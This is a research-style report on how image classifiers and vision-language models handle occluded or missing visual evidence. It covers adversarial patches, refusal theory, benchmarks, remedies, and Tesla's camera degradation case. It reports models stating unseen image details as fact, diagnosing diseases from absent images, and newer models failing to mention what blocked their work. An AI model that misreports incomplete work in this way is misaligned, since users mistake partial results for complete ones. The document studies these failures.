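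The proposal's main text requires 80% accuracy on clean pictures, while its detailed rules require perfect accuracy on 80% of them, with refusals on at most 20%. The detailed rules are stricter because they exclude a model that answers everything and gets a fifth of the pictures wrong. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) explain that they discarded ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle, to make the task as easy as possible for defenders.

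The organisers first ran a warm-up with fixed attacks that used small changes, rotations and shifts. Scores are accuracy at 80% coverage. An ordinary ResNet scored 100% on clean pictures and 92.2% on rotated and shifted ones, but 1.6% on pictures with L∞-bounded noise. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on every test. The organisers said they were checking the entry and preparing the full contest, which they do not appear to have opened. The perfect score is weak evidence of safety because the attacks were fixed in advance and none was a patch.

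Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained models to lose confidence as a picture moves away from the training data. They attack each training picture with noise δ up to a limit ε, as in ordinary adversarial training, but change the label they teach. The correct label gets the weight

λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰,

and the rest is spread evenly over all the labels. At a tenth of the limit, λ is 0.35. At half the limit it is 0.001, so the model learns to give every label almost the same probability. The hope is that it will stay unsure even further out, where it has seen no examples.

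The confidence threshold was set so that the model refused at most 1% of the clean pictures it classified correctly. The table shows the error rate on attacked pictures that got past the threshold. The model from ordinary adversarial training could refuse in the same way, and both methods trained only on noise of up to 0.03.

| Attack | House numbers, ordinary | House numbers, Stutz | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Stutz |
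|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Noise of 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 change of size 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Any change to 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

The border attack is the closest to a patch, because the attacker fully controls a connected region. That region covers 34% of these small pictures, but it lies at the edge and hides little of the object. Stutz and colleagues did not test a patch on or beside the object. Refusal generalized well to the border attack on house numbers but poorly on CIFAR-10, so it would be rash to expect it to stop patches on full-sized photographs.

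The method worked best on images that contained no object. When the attacker started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the model's confidence, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model accepted 75.0% of the resulting images as real objects, and the model trained with the method accepted none. But the method also trains a model to be less confident about pictures with faint noise, so it would refuse to classify the noisy 70 sign that it ought to read.

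### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that a model allowed to refuse can keep its errors low on any test pictures. In their setup, the learner trains a two-label classifier h on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything then takes n fresh test examples and replaces any number of them with anything. The learner decides which examples to refuse only after seeing this batch, without labels.

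With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of the batch that the learner gets wrong and the share of the original test examples that it would refuse are at most

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available classifiers are. It is the largest number of examples they can label in every possible way.

The method looks for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test examples. It refuses the examples on which the two disagree, then repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. At that point h cannot be making many errors on the examples it still answers. Otherwise the true labelling would be another such classifier, and the search would have continued. Because the method never refuses a training example, it seldom refuses test examples that resemble the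 training examples.

The method needs to see the whole batch because an attacker who finds one picture the model gets wrong can submit a thousand near-identical copies, and the repetition may be the only sign of an attack. A car that has to read a sign immediately can't wait for a batch, but an operator could still use the method to find attacks afterwards.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. The error bound shrinks with the square root of d/n, which is slower than the rate of roughly d/n possible without an attacker or a shift, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. Even for very simple classifiers with d = 10, a million training examples and a million test examples only reduce the bound to about 2%. For image networks with millions of weights, d is so large that the bound is useless in practice.

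Refusals of unfamiliar pictures have no fixed limit, so the model may refuse every picture from the snowstorm. The main theorem also assumes that some available classifier is perfect, which is impossible when a sticker covers the decisive digit. If the best available classifier is wrong on 1% of pictures, the unavoidable errors and refusals can be on the order of 10%.

### How much easier is detection?

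*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, a defense that detects norm-bounded changes up to some distance can be turned into one that classifies the changed inputs correctly up to half that distance.

Take a detector that labels a clean picture x correctly and, for every picture within distance ε of x, either gives the same label or refuses. One can turn it into a classifier that always answers and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

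1. Run the detector on the attacked picture x̂. If it answers, return its label.
2. If it refuses, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector answers, and return that label.

The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector answers x. Anything it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the new classifier is right. It is too slow to use because it has to search a vast number of pictures, but it needs no extra training data. Lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does, so a detector deserves suspicion if it could be turned into a remarkably robust classifier.

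Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%. Most of the detectors' designers had tested them only against fixed attacks. Certified results fit the theorem much better. One defence certified the right label for 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures under noise of 4/255, and another certified detection for 37% under noise of 8/255.

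Tramèr leaves patches as an open question because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a proper distance. If one picture has a patch on the left and another has one on the right, no single patch of that size turns one picture into the other. But the argument does work if distance is defined as the smallest number of fixed-size squares needed to cover every changed pixel. A detector that withstands two patches then implies a slow classifier that withstands one, and the reverse also holds. The option to refuse therefore makes the problem easier by about a factor of two for hostile patches, as it does for noise.

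Under plain occlusion, refusal makes it possible to handle cases that no classifier can if it must always answer. Suppose grey tape makes a 30 sign and a 70 sign look identical. A detector can read both signs correctly when they are clean and refuse them when they are covered, whereas a classifier that always answers must misread at least one of the covered signs. The proof doesn't rule this out because it requires a distance that is the same in both directions, and tape can hide a 70 but can't restore it. Refusal is therefore essential when occlusion removes the evidence, but only a modest help when the evidence is still there.

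### How refusal goes wrong in use

A model can avoid every error by refusing every picture. Tramèr's definition excludes this by counting a refusal on a clean picture as a failure, and the contest and Stutz's test had similar conditions. These conditions are necessary, but a model could meet them by reading every clean sign and still refuse any sign with a sticker on it, even if the sticker were on the pole. To detect this, testers need pictures that are partly covered but still readable.

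Forced refusal is a harder problem, because anyone with tape can cover a camera. One reply is that a model that always answers would only be guessing when the camera is covered, and a visible failure is usually better than a hidden one. That holds only if the system can do something safe after refusing. If stopping is more dangerous than a wrong reading, c is greater than k and Chow's rule favours answering. Forcing a refusal is also easier if any unfamiliar object triggers one, because a sticker almost anywhere in view will work. If the model refuses only when it has lost the decisive evidence, the attacker has to cover the digit itself. CrossCert formally defends against this attack by guaranteeing that a patch cannot trigger a warning, though the guarantee held for only a minority of ImageNet pictures.

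People may also stop paying attention to warnings. At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert gives 565 warnings, about 400 of them on pictures that the classifier classifies correctly. If one picture in 10,000 carried a patch, a reviewer would see about 5,650 warnings for every attack. HiCert makes 55 fewer silent errors than the basic rule, and 165 of its warnings are on misclassified pictures. If reviewers ignored a third of HiCert's warnings but acted on all of the basic rule's, HiCert would lose its advantage.

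Zhou and colleagues noticed that very similar pictures often get different results, and suggest taking several pictures in quick succession before deciding. This should remove many false alarms caused by an unlucky angle. It could also give an attacker several chances to get past the warning, depending on how the system combines the pictures. If people have to review the warnings, their attention should count toward c, which then rises with the number of warnings.

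Refusals may also be distributed unfairly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), by Jones and colleagues, found that refusal can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. Suppose a model relies on a clear road surface to recognise signs and is tested on 100 signs in snow. It reads 60 correctly with low confidence and misreads 40 with high confidence. If it refuses the 30 signs with the lowest confidence, all of which it read correctly, its accuracy on the rest falls from 60% to 43%. Average accuracy over all weather may still improve, so nobody would notice the drop without measuring accuracy in snow separately.

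Refusal worked better in that study when the model was equally accurate on every group before it refused anything. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes the suggested remedy, a training method that concentrates on the group with the worst results. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their own method to make up for unrepresentative training data, as with commercial programs that misjudged the gender of dark-skinned people. Refusing those faces more often would also be harmful, and they recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning for the task. A vision system that rarely works at night has the same problem, because high overall coverage doesn't help someone who only drives after dark.

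### When to hold and when to refuse

These objections are reasons to be precise about when a model should refuse, not to make it always answer. A model should keep its answer only while the visible evidence supports it. A goal that rewards only stability will therefore reward lucky guesses, and rewarding only caution will favor useless models. It would be better to require that, for every change within the threat model, the system keeps its label if the trustworthy part of the picture still fits only that label, and refuses if that part fits more than one.

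Researchers can test whether a model answers and refuses when it should by showing each covered picture to several people, who may answer "cannot tell". If they agree on a label, the model should give it, and if they can't tell, the model should refuse. The success rates for answering and refusing should be reported separately, so that a high rate for one doesn't mask a low rate for the other. A model that always answers has a success rate of zero for refusing, and one that always refuses has a success rate of zero for answering.

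People disagree about whether a model should guess from context. Suppose 95% of the signs on a certain road read 70 and the rest read 30, and mud covers the first digit of one of them. Guessing 70 is wrong 5% of the time. If an error is as bad as ten refusals, the model should guess under Chow's rule, and for mud that seems reasonable. But an attacker would cover only the 30 signs, and the guess would then be wrong every time. Background frequencies are good evidence only if a sign's chance of being covered doesn't depend on what it shows. Where attacks are plausible and errors are serious, I would count only what is visible on the sign as evidence and treat a guess from context as a refusal.

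### Who draws the line

Chow's rule requires knowing how bad an error is relative to a refusal, which neither the images nor the training data can supply. Every threshold implies an answer. Raising HiCert's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 98 refusals and avoids 7 errors, which makes sense only if an error is at least 14 times as bad as a refusal. Zhou and colleagues leave the threshold to the user. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a target error rate instead, which someone still has to choose.

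The people who decide when a system should refuse often don't bear the consequences. A manufacturer's customers complain to it about needless warnings, but many of the people a misread sign could injure are not its customers, so without outside rules the manufacturer has a reason to give errors too little weight. It would be fairer for developers to publish error and refusal rates for each condition, including covered and attacked pictures, and for operators to choose a threshold for their own use. Where outsiders bear much of the risk, a public authority should set the highest acceptable rate of silent errors, along with a minimum share of pictures the system must answer, so that nobody can meet the limit by refusing everything.

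## Do current models notice when the evidence is missing?

A rule for refusing works only if a model becomes less confident when the evidence disappears, and image classifiers often did not. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues blanked out pixels in small CIFAR-10 pictures, starting with those that mattered least to the network's confidence. The networks were still confident of a picture's label with 95% of it gone, when only about 51 of its 1,024 pixels remained and people could make out nothing meaningful in them. On ImageNet, pixels near the edge of the picture could be enough for a confident classification.

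These leftover pixels carry real regularities of the dataset and are enough on their own for high accuracy on test pictures. A classifier that relies on such regularities may look robust when testers measure its accuracy on covered objects, even where a person would answer "cannot tell".

Vision-language models output text, so they can reply that something is blocking the view. Tests from 2026 show that they often answer the question instead.

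### A hidden object in a rendered room

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly with a benchmark called SpatialUncertain. Software generated 240 indoor scenes and picked target objects that were each the only one of their kind in the room, such as an ottoman. It then placed another object, such as a storage cabinet, between the camera and the target. To measure visibility, it rendered the view with and without the blocking object and compared how many pixels of the target showed. An ottoman that fills 4,000 pixels when unblocked and 120 behind the cabinet has a visibility of 3%.

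A target with less than 5% visibility counts as fully hidden. The multiple-choice questions ask whether the target is visible, where it is, which of two objects is nearer and which is larger. A model can still answer the first question about a fully hidden target, but the correct answer to the questions that depend on seeing it is "Cannot determine". For partly hidden targets, human reviewers kept only questions they could answer reliably from the image, so "Cannot determine" is wrong for those.

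| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 42.0% |
| Random choice | 32.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% |

On questions where "Cannot determine" was the only correct answer, GPT-5-mini chose it about a third as often as random choice would have. GPT-5.4 did far worse on these questions than the much older GPT-4o. GPT-4o's high score partly reflects general caution, since it also had the lowest score on answerable questions. But a model can do fairly well on both kinds of question, as Gemini 3.0 Flash did with the second-best score on each.

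The models' main problem was that they often chose a position for an object they could not see, even though they did well on the visibility questions. Refusals became only slightly more common as less of the target showed, and some models rarely refused even when less than 5% of it was visible. The multiple-choice format does not explain this, because 600 open-ended questions gave similar results. The 5% cut-off may be slightly unfair to the models, since a visible sliver of a large bookshelf could be enough to place it.

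### Questions about pictures that are not there

A simpler test is to leave out the image altogether. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about images without attaching any. They counted a "mirage" whenever a model described visual details without expressing doubt or pointing out that the image was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind testers commonly add, most did it 90% to 100% of the time.

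Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing any image, 200 times for each kind. It often reported no abnormality or gave no diagnosis, but overall it diagnosed diseases more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails, a patient could receive an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message.

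*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, October 2026) removed the images from 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs and counted explicit refusals. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about whether two views were consistent and 293 of 300 about which objects were closer together, but only 21 of 700 about how many objects there were.

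The prompts probably reduced refusals. The counting prompt, for example, asked for "only one integer and no explanation", so a model that followed it exactly could not report that the images were missing. Gemma sometimes refused despite such instructions, though rarely when asked to count. Deployed systems often need answers in a fixed format too, so a format with no way to refuse is a risk.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash in November 2026 on questions about short videos. On questions that the video could not answer, both models refused less often without the video than with it. GPT-6.1 Terra's refusal rate fell from 47.9% to 5.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 39.4% to 15.8%. Some of the other replies may have been hedged guesses, which do not count as refusals. Even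 so, a model that checked for evidence first would have refused nearly every question without the video.

### What a benchmark score can hide

If a model can answer questions about a picture without seeing it, its score on those questions is weak evidence of how well it sees. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the images and about 48% without them, even though MMMU-Pro was built by filtering out questions that text-only models could solve.

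These percentages overstate the problem somewhat because they include lucky guesses. The MMMU-Pro questions have four options, so random guessing gets 25% right. GPT-5.1 scored 51 points above that with the images and 23 points above it without them, so it kept about 45% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 63% of its raw score. On benchmarks with yes-or-no questions, guessing accounts for even more of the score.

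Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, it beat all the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, the model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of the benchmark's questions, and its score shows that those questions contain clues to the answers.

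To correct for such clues, Asadi and colleagues delete every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks. Many of the deleted questions may have contained no such clues, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions. The method also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the questions left from a five-option microscopy benchmark, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The method can therefore help compare the models, but its scores do not measure how well they interpret images.

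In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that some mirages occur because the model answers from the wording alone, and others because it forms an internal representation of a picture it never received. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They trained linear probes, which classify answers using a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to recognise mirage-like answers. On radiology questions, the probes were right 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 59% to 62% for a classifier that used only the text of the answers.

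Probes that compared activations with and without the image reached 97%, but this is less impressive than it looks because the labels came from a similar comparison. A model may also give the same answer with and without the image because the image confirms what the wording suggests. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages have two causes, based on differences between benchmarks. If they are right, better-worded questions would remove only some mirages.

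### When a cautious guess is right

The tests so far treat each question as either answerable or not, but a picture can also narrow down the answer without settling it. In the November video study, Zhang, Liu and colleagues give the example of a worker scraping a patch of floor beside finished flooring. The video does not show what happens next, but the finished floor is a good clue. Their benchmark, ClueProbe, has 1,721 questions about 598 household and first-person videos. Annotators labelled 661 questions answerable, which call for a plain answer; 429 guessable, which call for a guess stated as uncertain; and 631 unanswerable, which call for a refusal.

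Each model answered every question under two prompts. The plain prompt asked for a brief answer, and the three-way prompt allowed an answer, a hedged guess or a refusal. The table shows how often the two newest models gave the right response.

| Question and right response | GPT-6.1 Terra, plain | GPT-6.1 Terra, three-way | Gemini 3.8 Flash, plain | Gemini 3.8 Flash, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
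| Answerable: correct answer | 97.7% | 92.4% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Guessable: correct hedged guess | 3.3% | 49.8% | 2.1% | 24.3% |
| Unanswerable: refusal | 47.9% | 78.0% | 39.4% | 86.2% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra gave the answer the clues supported on 85.5% of guessable questions, but almost always stated it as fact. The three-way prompt helped a great deal and only slightly reduced accuracy on answerable questions. GPT-6.1 Terra refused only 0.3% of those, so most of its 5.3-point drop probably came from hedging answers it should have stated plainly. When the missing evidence was covered or outside the frame, the two models refused 84.1% and 91.9% of unanswerable questions. They did worse when the object was in view but too small or blurred to identify.

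Whether a hedged guess is useful depends on who receives it. Someone asking about a home video can use an answer like "probably new flooring", but a car's software has to turn "probably 70" into a speed, so it needs its own rule for when to act on a guess.

### Why models answer anyway

One explanation is that training and grading reward models for answering. Ordinary benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a guess among four options scores 0.25 points on average, while a refusal scores zero. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour those that guess. Under Chow's rule, a wrong answer would score lower than a refusal.

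He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, suspect that the same bias arises when developers train models to be helpful, because this training mostly rewards substantive replies. They did not test this by training a model with different rewards, but they did show that the prompt makes a large difference. Their benchmark has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. On average, eight open models refused 11.4% of the unanswerable test questions when told only to answer, but identified 78.0% of them when asked whether each question was answerable. For three closed models, the figures were 16.3% and 94.9%.

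These models are therefore much better at judging whether a question is answerable than their ordinary answers suggest. But asking them this directly also made them too cautious. The closed models wrongly judged 31.6% of the answerable questions to be unanswerable, though they refused only 2.0% of those questions when just asked to answer them.

He and Chen also looked for a sign of missing evidence inside a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They calculated the average difference between its internal activations on answerable and unanswerable questions, then scored new questions by where their activations fell along the direction of that difference. In a late layer, an answerable question scored higher than an unanswerable one about 90% of the time, even when the model was simply answering. The activations therefore contained useful information about whether evidence was missing, but the model's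 answers rarely reflected it.

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, test this idea more thoroughly with simulated physics videos. Each pair has one video that shows the outcome and another that hides it behind a wall or stops too early. Other questions are impossible to answer even with the full video. Pramono and colleagues score a model as

accuracy × max(0, correct refusals − false refusals),

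where accuracy and false refusals come from the answerable cases and correct refusals from the unanswerable ones, each as a share from 0 to 1. A model that always refuses scores zero, and so does one that never refuses. Without a hint that refusing was allowed, the best of 16 models scored 0.292.

Probes again detected a difference inside the models between answerable and unanswerable cases. A probe trained only on whether a wall hid the outcome could also separate sensible from impossible questions about unobstructed videos. It scored the impossible case higher 91% of the time, so it was detecting more than walls. This figure is somewhat inflated, because Pramono and colleagues chose the best of 37 layers after seeing the test results. The probes worked about as well on cases where the model had confidently given an unsupported answer.

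A probe shows only that information is present, so Pramono and colleagues also changed the activations. They computed the average difference in activations between unanswerable and answerable cases, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B. When the difference came from occlusion cases and the prompt allowed refusal, adding it raised refusals on answerable videos from 11% to 75%, and subtracting it cut refusals on unanswerable videos from 67% to 22%. The signal can therefore affect whether the model refuses. With the ordinary prompt, adding it had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, although it worked on LLaVA-Video-7B.

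Longer reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate on unanswerable cases by 4 to 13 points, depending on the type of case, but made one Qwen3-VL model worse. In about a quarter of a sample of the Qwen model's unsupported answers, the written reasoning included doubts that were missing from the final answer. Pramono and colleagues suggest that the model's training rewarded committed reasoning without penalising speculation, but they have not tested this.

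Another explanation is that the answer may not depend on the relevant part of the picture at all. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurs the region that a question asks about and measures how much the model's output changes. If f(x, q) is the probability that the model gives each possible next word for picture x and question q, and x′ is the blurred picture, the measure is

KL( f(x, q) ‖ f(x′, q) ).

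KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Across six open models and three benchmarks, it stayed below 0.05 on 40% to 97% of the questions, so the blur hardly affected those answers. The blur was still detectable in the models' vision components. On 83 of these questions, probes on those components distinguished blurred from clean pictures 72% to 79% of the time, while the model's preferred next word changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions.

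This does not necessarily indicate a fault. Detecting a blur is easier than recognising what it hides, so the probes do not show that the vision component had the information needed to answer. The rest of the picture may also settle the question, in which case an unchanged answer is a sign of occlusion robustness. In one check, blurring the whole picture left the output nearly unchanged on only 6% of questions, so the model did use the image. Zhang's error rates also do not consistently link unchanged output to mistakes. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B had an error rate of 10.5% on the questions where its output changed least and zero where it changed most. On another, the rates were 15.0% and 25.0%.

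### What helps, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may refuse. In the physics test, models refused 3% to 49% of unanswerable cases without this instruction and 34% to 86% with it, and accuracy barely changed for most of them. Prompting worked less well on SpatialUncertain. Telling GPT-5-mini to check whether the target was visible and the viewpoint reliable raised its score on unanswerable questions from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 66.2% to 54.7%. Refusing only when necessary is probably harder on SpatialUncertain because it also includes partly covered objects that a model should still recognise, whereas the physics test compares a full view with a missing outcome.

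The value of that trade-off depends on how often evidence is missing. If one question in ten is unanswerable and every lost correct answer became a refusal, the prompt turns 22 wrong answers and about 104 right ones into refusals per 1,000 questions. The prompt is worth using only if a wrong answer is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a refusal. If only one question in a hundred is unanswerable, a wrong answer has to be about 53 times as bad.

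Newer models may still need such instructions in other kinds of work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the two models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests of whether they mention what blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If a model doesn't mention a missing file or a covered sign, the user may mistake an incomplete result for a complete one.

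Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples, can teach refusal more directly. On SpatialUncertain, it substantially improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both answerable and unanswerable questions about covered objects. But on a related task, where the camera angle made the smaller of two objects look larger, the tuned model refused 86.2% of the questions and answered the other 13.8% correctly. It had mostly learned to refuse rather than to work out the true sizes.

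In the video study, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tuned Qwen3-VL-8B twice on the same data, changing only the response they taught for guessable questions. When they taught it to refuse those questions, it refused 91.6% of guessable questions in the test and 15.7% of answerable ones. When they taught it to make a hedged guess, it gave a correct hedged guess on 40.4% of guessable questions, up from 1.6% before tuning, and refused only 2.1% of answerable ones. They changed only the part of the model that processes language, so it did not need better vision. This is the best evidence that the problem lies partly in what developers teach, though it does not prove that rewards in the original training caused it.

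Tuning may not carry over to types of questions that weren't used in training. He and Chen trained models to first output a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable", then a response consistent with it. On their own benchmark, this raised the share of correct decisions to answer or refuse from 56.7% to 86.3% for the smaller of two models. On two other benchmarks, it raised the share only from 53.3% to 56.8% and from 50.6% to 55.4%. Accuracy on ordinary picture questions hardly changed.

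Refusal benchmarks can also contain clues to which questions are unanswerable. In one that He and Chen checked, a classifier that saw only the questions and answer options could tell which questions were answerable 90% of the time. On part of another, a classifier that saw only the images was almost always right, because the designers had made questions unanswerable by blanking out table cells. A model can score well on such tests by recognising how the designers removed the evidence, without checking whether enough remains.

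Developers can also steer a model without retraining it. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. They find some features that are more active when the model correctly refuses and others that are more active when it correctly answers. While the model processes the prompt, they strengthen the first group and weaken the second. They make a larger adjustment when the refusal features are already active, which is meant to keep the model from refusing answerable questions.

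The test used an older model, LLaVA 1.6, and multiple-choice questions with "Unanswerable" as an option. Steering raised the model's score on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% but cut its accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. A simpler method, steering the raw activations without separating them into sparse features, gave 45.2% and 33.1%, so the sparse features added little. On questions where the right answer was missing from the options, refusing whenever the model's confidence was low worked better than steering.

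The table compares remedies for which the studies report both sides of the trade-off.

| Remedy | Model and test | Correct on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt about visibility and viewpoint | GPT-5-mini, SpatialUncertain | 8.4% → 30.4% | 66.2% → 54.7% |
| Three-way prompt | GPT-6.1 Terra, ClueProbe | 47.9% → 78.0% | 97.7% → 92.4% |
| Prompt to refuse if unsure | LLaVA 1.6, UNK-VQA | 33.2% → 93.8% | 37.5% → 6.1% |
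| Steering with sparse features | LLaVA 1.6, UNK-VQA | 33.2% → 50.3% | 37.5% → 31.5% |
| Tuning to refuse guessable questions | Qwen3-VL-8B, ClueProbe | 86.8% → 99.2% | 89.3% → 79.9% |
| Tuning to guess from clues | Qwen3-VL-8B, ClueProbe | 86.8% → 87.3% | 89.3% → 84.4% |

The Qwen3-VL-8B figures use the three-way prompt both before and after tuning. All six remedies lowered accuracy on answerable questions, by widely varying amounts. A prompt made LLaVA 1.6 refuse almost everything, while the three-way prompt helped GPT-6.1 Terra with only a modest loss of accuracy on those questions. The tests differ too much to show how much of this difference is due to the newer model, so a developer has to measure both columns for their own model, prompt and kind of missing evidence.

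## What should a deployed system do when its view is blocked?

When a model answers "cannot tell", the machine or the staff around it must decide what to do next, and the refusal is only as safe as that action. A chatbot exchange can end with that answer, but a car travelling at 110 km/h still covers 31 metres every second, a robot arm may be holding a full glass over a table, and a patient still needs a diagnosis.

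### What can follow a refusal

Handing over to a person works well in a clinic, where a radiologist can read the scan later or order a new one. In a car, it works only if the driver is already watching or has enough time to take over. At 110 km/h, a car travels 306 metres during a ten-second warning. If fog limits the view to 100 metres, the car covers that distance in just over three seconds, so it has to start slowing down before the driver takes over.

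When one sensor is blocked, the system may be able to use another. Radar can detect a stopped lorry through fog or dust, but it cannot read a digit covered by a sticker on a speed-limit sign. A stored map may contain the speed limit, but roadworks can make it out of date. If the same snow can cover two sensors, both are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates suggest.

If a robot can move its camera around an obstacle, its best choice is often to look again from another position, as drivers do when they edge forward at a junction with a hedge on the corner. Moving becomes dangerous when the only way to see into the hidden space is to enter it. Waiting for the next frame helps if a passing van is blocking the view, but not if there is mud on the lens.

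Slowing down has a simple rule behind it. A car with speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a can stop within a visible distance d if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car doing 110 km/h needs 93 metres to stop. If it can see only 40 metres, it should do no more than 69 km/h so that it can stop within that distance. This rule reduces the risk of hitting something ahead but doesn't account for traffic behind. A car that stops completely in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle to the drivers approaching it, who may be in the same fog.

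The last option, often called occlusion-aware driving, is to carry on as if the hidden area held a hazard. If a parked van 10 metres ahead could be hiding a child about to step out, the same formula gives a top speed of 30 km/h. But when the van is only 2 metres ahead, it gives 10 km/h, and a car that strictly obeyed it would crawl along every street with parked vehicles. Designers therefore have to limit the assumption, for instance by setting how fast a hidden pedestrian might move. If they assume too little danger, the car could hit someone, but if they assume too much, it will drive so slowly that other drivers overtake it in dangerous places.

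### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The best public record of a deployed system with a degraded view is the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to supervise. It relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added a "degradation detection system", software that is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

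NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, according to the opening notice as quoted by Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site. The notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026 the agency had narrowed this to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, so the case is now about the system not refusing when it should.

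NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarizes the first stage, lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

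Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In its notice opening the second stage, NHTSA expressed concern about the updated software as well as the original.

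Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of vision from glare. Even if this is right, fog and dust remain a problem. According to FIPA, a Canadian freedom-of-information group, Tesla's general defence in another federal investigation of FSD is that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. But drivers can intervene only after noticing that something is wrong, and someone looking through a clear windscreen may not realise that a camera is dazzled.

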